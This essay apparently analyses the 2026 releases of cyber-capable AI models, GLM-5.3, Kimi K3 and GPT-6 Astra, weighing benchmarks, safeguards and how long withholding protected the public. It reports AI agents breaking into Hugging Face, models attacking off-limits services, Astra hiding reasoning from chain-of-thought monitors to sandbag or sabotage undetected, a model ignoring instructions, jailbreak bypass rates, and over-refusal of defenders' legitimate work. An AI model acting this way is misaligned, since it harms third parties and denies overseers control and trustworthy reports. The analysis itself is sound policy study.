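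### Kimi K3 reaches the end of the network

Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to complete "The Last Ones", arrived slightly before the projected window. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced it on 16 July and has since published the weights, which it had planned to do by 27 July. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

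Kimi K3 was further behind Mythos Preview than its one success in ten, against Mythos Preview's original three, might suggest. It reached step 17 on average, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. By July the best American models averaged 28.5.

Kimi K3 came nowhere near Mythos Preview at building exploits, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold that model. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own code in any of the 41 cases, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. It still scored 32% because the benchmark gives credit for earlier stages, such as making the program crash, but an attacker can do little with most of those stages alone. Kimi K3's release did mean that anyone could sooner download a tool for attacking small, badly defended networks that they already had a way into.

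### Whether GLM-5.3 caught up

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the improvement entirely to further training, including reinforcement learning. An open-weight developer can therefore gain a lot of hacking ability in two months without paying to train a new base model. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger flaws that have already been described, but was well behind it at building exploits.

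Anthropic made the most direct comparison with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In that comparison, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

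Those are success rates of 12% and 14%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both look low beside the 21 of 41 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited in the May results. The likely reason is that the 410 attempts were ten at each of the 41 flaws, and these rates count every attempt. A model that exploits a flaw once in ten tries would then score 10% on that flaw instead of getting full credit for it.

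ExploitBench uses flaws that developers have already repaired, and a model may have seen the repair, or even an exploit, during training. This is a concern with GLM-5.3 because the security research firm Irregular found in separate tests that the model kept reproducing code from memory after being told not to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code was behind roughly 80% of the successes Irregular examined. Memorised code that works is still useful to an attacker, but a model that recalls old exploits won't necessarily be able to write new ones. Mythos Preview may have benefited from memory on ExploitBench too.

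Anthropic's other experiments partly address this objection. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, and the model chained them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The model can't have memorised these flaws, because they were previously unknown. However, skilled researchers took part in the search, so the result doesn't show what the model would find alone or what a less skilled attacker would achieve with it.

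The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash needed less help with known flaws. Given public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other, it combined them into a working exploit in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Exploits built this quickly endanger anyone who installs updates late.

Anthropic has an interest in these findings, because they confirm its prediction that such abilities would spread and they make a cheap competitor look irresponsible. But they also show that its withheld model was no longer unique. Other testers mostly agree that other models were catching up, though not on exactly how far behind they were. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers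 say*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both date from April, four months before GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 looked weaker in Irregular's tests, where it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. That was still the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. In a similar but not identical test, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten. These results show how far GLM-5.3 trailed the best model of the autumn, but not whether it had reached Mythos Preview's level from April.

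No public test seems to have compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview at searching whole programs for unknown flaws under equal conditions. But the evidence indicates that by the end of August, anyone with enough computing power could run a model about as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting known flaws in V8 and at least somewhat useful for finding new ones. If that counts as comparable, the restriction protected the public for just under five months from attackers who couldn't get past a hosted model's safeguards. GLM-5.3's safeguards added little protection, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

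Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before releasing them, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed in October to ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. These decisions could lengthen the lag behind future models, but they don't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

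### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Some critics say other models had little to match, because weaker ones could already find the same flaws. In June Axios reported that researchers could find many of the bugs without Mythos-class models, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells such a system, so its claim needs as much scrutiny as Anthropic's. The claim is plausible, though, because Mozilla had found many Firefox bugs with Opus 4.6 before it got Mythos Preview.

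How much a reproduction proves depends on what the model was given. Suppose a tester gives a small model the 50 lines of OpenBSD that contain the 27-year-old flaw and asks whether anything is wrong with them. Someone has already done most of the searching for the model. The question also hints that the code has a flaw, and a model that calls all code unsafe would pass the test.

A hypothetical example shows what such a test misses. A program has 10,000 files, one of which contains a serious flaw. A cheap model costs 2 cents per file, detects the flaw in one reading out of ten, and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless files. A strong model costs 50 cents per file, detects the flaw in eight readings out of ten, and raises a false alarm on 0.2% of harmless files.

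| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Average passes through the program to find the flaw | 10 | 1.25 |
| Cost of the model | $2,000 | $6,250 |
| False alarms along the way | About 5,000 | About 25 |

The cheaper model finds the flaw for a third of the price, but someone then has to pick it out from about 5,000 false alarms. Showing both models only the flawed file would measure how often they notice the flaw, but not how many false alarms they raise.

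Real searches have this problem too. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the CyberGym team's models produced 759 crashes, but manual checks confirmed only nine zero-days. It also notes that CyberGym doesn't measure the ability to discover vulnerabilities.

A more recent test of open-weight models has a similar gap. In November the Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and gave every model the same 100 leads to investigate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security created the applications for the test, so no model could have memorised the answers. But the leads narrowed the search, and the published costs, as low as 81 cents per confirmed flaw,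 left out the work of finding them. The test didn't include any version of Mythos.

Good software around a model can help narrow down the suspected flaws. Mozilla's filter, for example, discarded any that the model couldn't reproduce. With a filter like that, the cheap model's 5,000 false alarms would take up computing time instead of an engineer's time. But the filter would also discard a real flaw if the model couldn't write a test that triggers it, so a weaker model can keep up in the search only as far as it can write those tests.

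A fair reproduction of Anthropic's showcased findings would give the model the entire unpatched program, with no hint about where to look, and count the false alarms. It would also use a model trained before April 2026, because newer models' training data may include descriptions of the flaws.

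## GPT-6 Astra: general release with cyber functions restricted

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, within days of Z.ai putting GLM-5.3's weights online. OpenAI judged that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company still sold the model to the public, but trained it to refuse advanced hacking requests and kept those functions for a small group of testers. Anthropic had divided its models in much the same way in June, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for defenders. OpenAI, however, had published a rule for such a model more than a year earlier. It also delayed the release partly because its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), not customers, had just broken into another company.

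### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do when a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework has two levels for cyber capability.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires of itself |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use |
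| Critical | Build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction | Adequate safeguards during development as well, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what they are |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are close together. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* counts a model as High if it can build working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. To count as Critical, the model must also do this alone and across many systems. Test scores inform the choice of level, but the final decision is a matter of judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

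### Trusted access before Astra

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High, which it did as a precaution. Security professionals could apply for less restricted models through Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI later made part of a larger programme, Daybreak. From April, the company also offered these users cyber models, beginning with GPT-5.4-Cyber.

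In August OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model with looser safeguards, so they can look for flaws, analyse malicious software, respond to break-ins and check patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, for people who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable or test a system by attacking it.

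Defenders had reason to want this, since many of them were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on a hacking test. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that the people who responded could not use frontier models during the incident. If he is right, safeguards meant to stop attackers also hindered the response.

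### From suspicion to release

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It continued internal work on the model that met stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the weights, and paused work that did not yet meet them.

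By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI was confident enough to classify Astra as its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Since the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. On that test, Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user administrator access.

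These are OpenAI's results, but those from AISI's Zero Energy simulation point the same way.

It is doubtful whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework called for a halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and in April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it halted only some of the work. OpenAI could argue that Astra was not officially Critical until September, and that the controls it announced on 7 August met the requirement to specify safeguards. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra fit for release under the old definitions.

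### Misuse by customers and misconduct by agents

OpenAI worried that a malicious customer could use Astra for an attack, or that the model could do something unauthorised while working for an honest customer. The break-in at Hugging Face happened without a malicious customer. The August delay combined responses to both dangers.

| What OpenAI did | What it was mainly responding to |
|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, right after the July break-in | The agents' conduct |
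| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | The agents' conduct |
| Held back its largest planned training run, for later versions of Astra, until 28 August | The risk of misconduct during training |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Astra's hacking ability, whoever directed it |
| Trained Astra to refuse more, and set stricter limits for suspicious accounts | Misuse by customers |
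| Reserved advanced cyber functions for testers | Misuse by customers |
| Added monitoring that can stop a task in the public version | Unauthorised actions by the model |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, and OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. Still, only the refusals, the account limits and the reserved functions resemble what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, since pausing training after a break-in would have made sense even for a laboratory without customers.

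It is also impossible to say how many days each cause added, because OpenAI had not missed an announced release date. The first customers got Astra 27 days after the company made its suspicion public.

To guard against misconduct, OpenAI set up detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated checks. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

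OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what the July agents had done. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark those agents had been working on, and surrounded them with infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, targeted that infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. Part of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading that text. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these results come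 mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. Even so, these abilities weaken a safeguard that OpenAI was extending to far more of its work.

### What customers got in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and API developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Users could ask the standard version to review code for security, but not to create exploits, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains. OpenAI gave a few testers access for advanced cyber work and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue afterwards.

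Hacking is harder to restrict cleanly than voice cloning. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised actions interrupts a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

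In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but if refusals were the only protection and each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of at least one success in eight tries. OpenAI therefore also screens requests with classifiers and monitors accounts over time, so an attacker may lose the account after repeated failed attempts.

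### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it. Reuters, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September, said this was because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI cited it as an example of a model it had held back to meet its safety standards.

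Trusted access would not have helped here, although from outside this looks like another model too dangerous to release. OpenAI can check that a hospital's security team is honest, but that doesn't stop the model from leaving the hospital's network and attacking somebody else's. Keeping the model from the public doesn't remove the danger either, as long as OpenAI's own staff run it, since the July break-in happened during testing.

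The measure min(D, E) doesn't fit misconduct by GPT-6.1 Astra itself. A rival's equally capable model can make it pointless to deny an attacker Astra, but it doesn't make GPT-6.1 Astra's own misconduct less harmful. Competition therefore gives OpenAI a commercial reason to release the model, but not a safety reason. OpenAI might also be able to reduce misconduct by training a model to respect its limits, a remedy that doesn't work on a customer with criminal intentions.

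### Wider access in November

OpenAI has loosened the cyber restriction for vetted users but kept it for everyone else. On 5 November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, which it also rated Critical. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that selected Daybreak Red customers got the model first, that the rest should get it within weeks, and that API requests must by default come from networks OpenAI has approved. OpenAI also offered early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual security researchers. Its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

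OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber for a problem the company had faced all summer, models attacking systems that were off limits. The test gave the model a hard assignment and put easily hacked but off-limits services nearby. The model attacked those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added instructions about staying in scope, GPT-6 Cyber didn't attack them in any run.

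The model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high-severity. In the Linux kernel, it reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Sources differ on how many of the flaws have been fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that all of them were patched. Riley writes only that Mozilla had fixed many of them, and ETV Bharat reports that some of the Linux fixes were still in progress.

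### Whether the restriction holds

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Both internal and outside testers looked for jailbreaks, but the refusal rates above are OpenAI's own figures, and no outside group seems to have published comparable figures for how often people get past the public version's safeguards. A lack of reported attacks using Astra would prove little after eleven weeks.

Irregular found Astra and GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. The public version's safety therefore depends on its safeguards rather than on a lack of skill, and somebody who got past all of them would have most of what OpenAI reserves for Red customers. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, so "Critical" does not mean that a model can break into every target.

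There is also some evidence that the limits are too strict. On a test of remote exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused them all. OpenAI intends this, since it reserves exploit work for the Red tier. But The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers have complained to TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is serious because attackers can download GLM-5.3 without applying for a tier, while defenders who can't show that a flaw is exploitable have trouble getting busy maintainers to fix it. However, GLM-5.3 did much worse than Astra in Irregular's simulated attacks, so opening Astra's full functions to everybody would have given attackers capabilities they did not yet have.

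### Who should decide

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, decided that Astra met it, judged its own safeguards sufficient and sold the model. Government agencies and outside specialists could test Astra, but OpenAI did not need their approval. The people whose software Astra can break into had no say in the release, although they would suffer much of the harm from a mistake. OpenAI also decides which defenders get its strongest tools, which in effect determines whose systems get the most thorough search for flaws.

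OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its launch posts for Astra, but after GLM-5.3 a company could plausibly do so, and it would itself judge whether it had met its own conditions.

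The best argument for leaving the decision with OpenAI is that it saw the test results first and went public within a day of drawing its conclusion. Governments have not obviously done better, as the American order against Fable 5 showed. But that order went wrong because officials acted without a settled procedure, which is a reason to write one rather than leave release decisions to the company selling the model.

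Reuters reported on 9 September, six days after Astra's launch, that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety regulation. Business Today's later article *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company also wants international standards that cover both open and closed models. The article is about AI systems that improve themselves, not cyber releases, but the point about open models applies to both, since a rule for American hosted services would not have covered GLM-5.3. Strict rules on published weights would also help OpenAI commercially, because they would fall hardest on its cheaper competitors. Rules are still worth having despite that interest, though it is a reason to look closely at who drafts them.

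## What the earlier cases show about a delay for cyber capability

The main cases since 2019 differ in what the developer feared, what it withheld, and how soon people could get the same thing elsewhere. In this table, "wide release" means opening the function that raised the concern to everyone, which can happen long after the model's launch.

| Model and date announced | Feared misuse | Held back | Comparable hosted model | Comparable open weights | Developer's own wide release | Use made of the interval |
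|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | Fake news, spam, impersonation | The larger versions | August 2019 (OpenGPT-2) | August 2019 (OpenGPT-2) | 5 November 2019 | Studies of credibility and detection |
| GPT-3, 11 June 2020 | Spam, harassment, astroturfing | The weights, and use without approval | Uncertain | Between July 2022 (BLOOM) and March 2023 (LLaMA) | 18 November 2021, hosted | Watching customers, rewriting the rules |
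| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Faked, violent and sexual pictures | Use without an invitation | August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | 28 September 2022, with filters | Better filters |
| LLaMA, 24 February 2023 | Not specified | The weights, except for approved researchers | Already available | March 2023 (its own leak) | None before the leak | None |
| Voice Engine's cloning function, 29 March 2024 | Impersonation, bank fraud | Copying a voice from a recording | Already available | Already available | None by October 2026 | Appeals to banks and lawmakers, consent checks |
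| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Finding and exploiting software flaws | The whole model, then its hacking functions | 23 April 2026 (GPT-5.5), with safeguards | End of August 2026 (GLM-5.3) | None by November 2026 | Repairing flaws, building safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | The same, plus the model's own misconduct | Advanced hacking functions | None established | None established | None by November 2026 | Safeguards and security controls |

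### The measure with real dates

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released the full model 264 days later, on 5 November, according to *The Model Too Dangerous to Release* (2019). The Brown students posted their copy between 20 and 29 August, 187 to 196 days after the announcement. The delay can't have protected anyone for longer than that, because outsiders could then use a comparable model.

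The same calculation seems to give a much worse result for Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), so D is 63 days. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after the announcement, which would limit the gain to 16 days, about a twelfth of what OpenAI gained with GPT-2.

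Both numbers are misleading on their own. The 63 days measure how long Anthropic withheld everything except the hacking ability it was worried about. Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and by late November Anthropic had still not opened those functions to the public, so the delay for hacking was already more than 230 days.

The 16 days apply only to someone who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, and even that person got a somewhat weaker tool than Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study by an economist at Queen Mary University of London. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120.

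| What the reader counts | D, days | E, days | Limit on protection, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model | 264 | 187–196 | 187–196 |
| Mythos Preview, any release by anyone | 63 | 16 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview's hacking functions, against someone who can defeat hosted safeguards | Over 230 | 16 or more | 16 or more |
| Mythos Preview's hacking functions, against someone who needs an unguarded model | Over 230 | About 143 | About 143 |
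| Voice Engine's cloning function | Over 900 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 143 days assumes that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights exactly two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August. E would fall to 67 days if the worry had been about finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 13 June, had roughly matched Claude in targeted tests of flaw detection. But GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench, so it was a poor substitute for exploiting flaws, the ability that had worried Anthropic most.

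Even 143 days is a short time for repairing software. A developer who took the customary 90 days to fix a flaw reported on 30 May would have finished on the day GLM-5.3 came out, and users would still have had to install the fix. So the first seven or eight weeks of the delay were much more useful than the rest, at least for flaws that take that long to fix.

### Whether Mythos Preview was another GPT-2

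Anthropic's announcement reminded many people of GPT-2 in 2019. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026) noted that no major developer had called a model too dangerous for the public since then, and that some cybersecurity experts did not accept the most alarming claims. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus summed up both episodes as "Scare, hype, release" and pointed out that some of the same people were involved in both, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark.

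When Fable 5 came out, Marcus observed that two months had passed without the world ending. That is weak evidence, because only vetted organisations had Mythos Preview during those two months, and the public then got a version that blocks hacking. A better test began when people could download GLM-5.3.

The evidence since then is mixed. The FBI warned on 13 November about ARTEX, open software for attacking systems with AI agents, according to 72news.ru (2026), which cites Axios. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But most real attacks still exploit old flaws that companies never fixed, according to experts cited in CNews' *Дальше будет хуже* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *New York Times*. In June, a consultant quoted in GuidePoint Security's *China's new open source model accelerates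 AI hacking threat* thought many of the AI-written exploits in circulation weren't very good.

Marcus was right that the worst had not happened, but three months with GLM-5.3 is too short a time to conclude that it won't. The GPT-2 case is a good reason to ask who would carry out an attack, not only what a model could do. The answer is clearer for hacking than for fake news, because criminals already make money by breaking into computers and would like to do it more cheaply.

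### Copying

Gokaslan and colleagues built OpenGPT-2 partly to show that OpenAI's plan was unsound. The plan depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, but two students had copied it.

Nobody has done anything similar with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, which shares its base model with GLM-5.3, has 744 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as GPT-2. Two days after the announcement, Romero (2026) estimated in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* that only three to five companies, all in the United States, could build such a model within a few months. He was right that students couldn't do it, but wrong that no company outside the United States could.

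The high cost protects the public less than one might expect, because a single company that publishes its weights supplies everyone. E depends on the fastest developer, and the average one doesn't matter. Suppose four companies would each take 24 months on average to publish a comparable model, with independent and exponentially distributed times. The average wait for the first of them is

$$\frac{24}{4}=6\ \text{months}.$$

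If three of the four decide never to publish, the average wait rises to 24 months. A developer that withholds a model should therefore care more about how many rivals would publish a matching one than about how many could build it. Mint made this point in April. It expected OpenAI and Google to release such models responsibly but had less confidence in open-source laboratories, particularly Chinese ones.

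### Publicity and false alarms

Anthropic benefited from the attention. Mint advised readers to treat the company's claims with some suspicion because it had built and tested the model and stood to gain from the result. Mint still took the warning seriously, partly because Google, a direct competitor with little reason to advertise Anthropic's model, had joined Project Glasswing. But Google also got early access to a useful tool, so its participation shows that it thought the model was good at finding flaws, not that it approved of withholding it.

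False alarms cost a developer some of its credibility. Suppose one in five powerful new models is truly dangerous, and a developer warns about all of those but also about half of the harmless ones. Its warnings are then right only a third of the time:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.5}=\frac13.$$

If an outside laboratory then tests each model the developer warns about, confirms every dangerous one, and wrongly confirms one harmless model in ten, a confirmed warning is right 83% of the time. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview therefore mattered a great deal, because they gave people who had stopped trusting such announcements a reason to believe this one.

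GPT-2 had no comparable test, and it isn't clear that it was strictly a false alarm, since OpenAI had only said it was unsure. As Romero points out, OpenAI was cautious in 2019 because it didn't know what its model could do, while Anthropic was cautious because it knew what its own model could do.

Anthropic could also show how large the change was. The Decoder reports a test on flaws in Firefox 147 in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. Before the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, had noticed a similar change in the AI-written security reports he received, which had been obviously wrong for months and then quite suddenly improved.

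A jump like this makes OpenAI's 2019 method less useful, because watching how people use a weaker version helps only if problems grow gradually as models become more capable. Anyone watching the public use Opus 4.6 would have seen almost no successful exploits of this kind, and could easily have concluded that the next model was safe to release too.

### Repairing software and warning readers

The best argument for treating the two cases differently is that developers can fix software flaws during a delay, and the fixes still work after it ends. OpenAI had no comparable remedy in 2019. Its detectors needed retraining for new kinds of text, and more time would not have made readers immune to plausible lies. Fixing a flaw also stops everyone from exploiting it, including governments. Mint expected that Glasswing might disable many of the American government's own cyber-weapons, which rely on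 unpatched flaws.

Mosk tested whether early access led to more repairs. He compared 13 large American firms that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules exclude, before and after the launch. The firms with access disclosed about 36 more vulnerabilities each per month than the comparison predicts, more than double their earlier rate. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones and took no longer to fix what people reported to them.

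The gain shrinks to about 40% when the comparison group is 26 large firms outside China, according to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Those firms could buy public American models such as Opus 4.7, so the smaller figure is probably closer to what Mythos Preview added beyond the tools already on sale.

Neither figure measures the value of withholding the model, which helped only if it kept attackers from finding the same flaws first.

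Mosk has some evidence on this too, but it is easy to overrate. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws, however, did not change. If a firm discloses 120% more flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share falls by

$$1-\frac{1}{2.2}\approx 55\%$$

without a single attack fewer. The result is good news in one respect, because publishing so many flaws could have given attackers new targets and apparently didn't. It doesn't show that the delay stopped attacks that would otherwise have happened.

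Early access also gave some help to companies outside the programme. After the launch, independent researchers who had searched only the 13 firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in other companies' products. Chinese and Russian firms could not use the model at all, and their customers and anyone connected to those customers' machines became no safer.

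A repair protects nobody until people install it, and Mosk could not observe whether they did. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn thinks installation is the hard part. Operators of critical systems may need physical access to a machine, or may have to update a few machines at a time to avoid an interruption. Repairing the Linux kernel also doesn't protect a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012.

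Installing security fixes in a hurry can also cause problems. Microsoft published over 1,400 fixes in October 2026, about ten times its usual number, CNews reports. In November, there were outages at Microsoft, Apple, a large bank and the National Security Agency, and commercial flights were halted across the United States. American officials found no sign of hackers and blamed most of the failures, though not the grounded flights, on mistakes in installing security updates. That explanation may be too broad, because Microsoft attributed its outage to a network change. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had publicly tied only the NSA's outage to a flaw discovered with AI.

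If anything, these outages support a longer delay. When attackers can already download a capable model, a company must either install an untested patch or leave the flaw open. While no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview, its partners had more time to test their patches.

The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth believes that attackers are now winning this race. In a post quoted in NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, she put the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning attacks begin a week before the flaw becomes public. She gave no source, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can strongly affect such an average. Her figure also seems to cover software in general. At the firms with early access, Mosk found that the share of flaws already under attack when they became public had fallen by 60% to 70%.

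### What Voice Engine had that a hacking model lacks

OpenAI switched off voice cloning by not accepting recordings from ordinary customers. This didn't damage the rest of the product, and honest users of the preset voices were never refused.

A developer can't remove hacking ability in the same way without making the model bad at programming, so Anthropic and OpenAI leave it in and screen requests.

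Screening inevitably blocks honest work. Let $p$ be the chance that a certain kind of request comes from an attacker, $H$ the harm from answering an attacker, and $C$ the cost of refusing an honest user. Blocking is the better policy when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If answering an attacker does 999 times as much harm as refusing an honest programmer, the developer should block every kind of request that comes from an attacker more than one time in a thousand. Nearly everyone it turns away will then be honest. A high rate of wrongly blocked work can therefore be justified, but only while $H$ is really that large.

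$H$ should include only the harm that an attacker couldn't have done with another model. Blocking a request that GLM-5.3 would answer for anyone prevents very little harm. Once a comparable model is available for download, $H$ may drop to, say, 19 times $C$, which raises the threshold to 5%.

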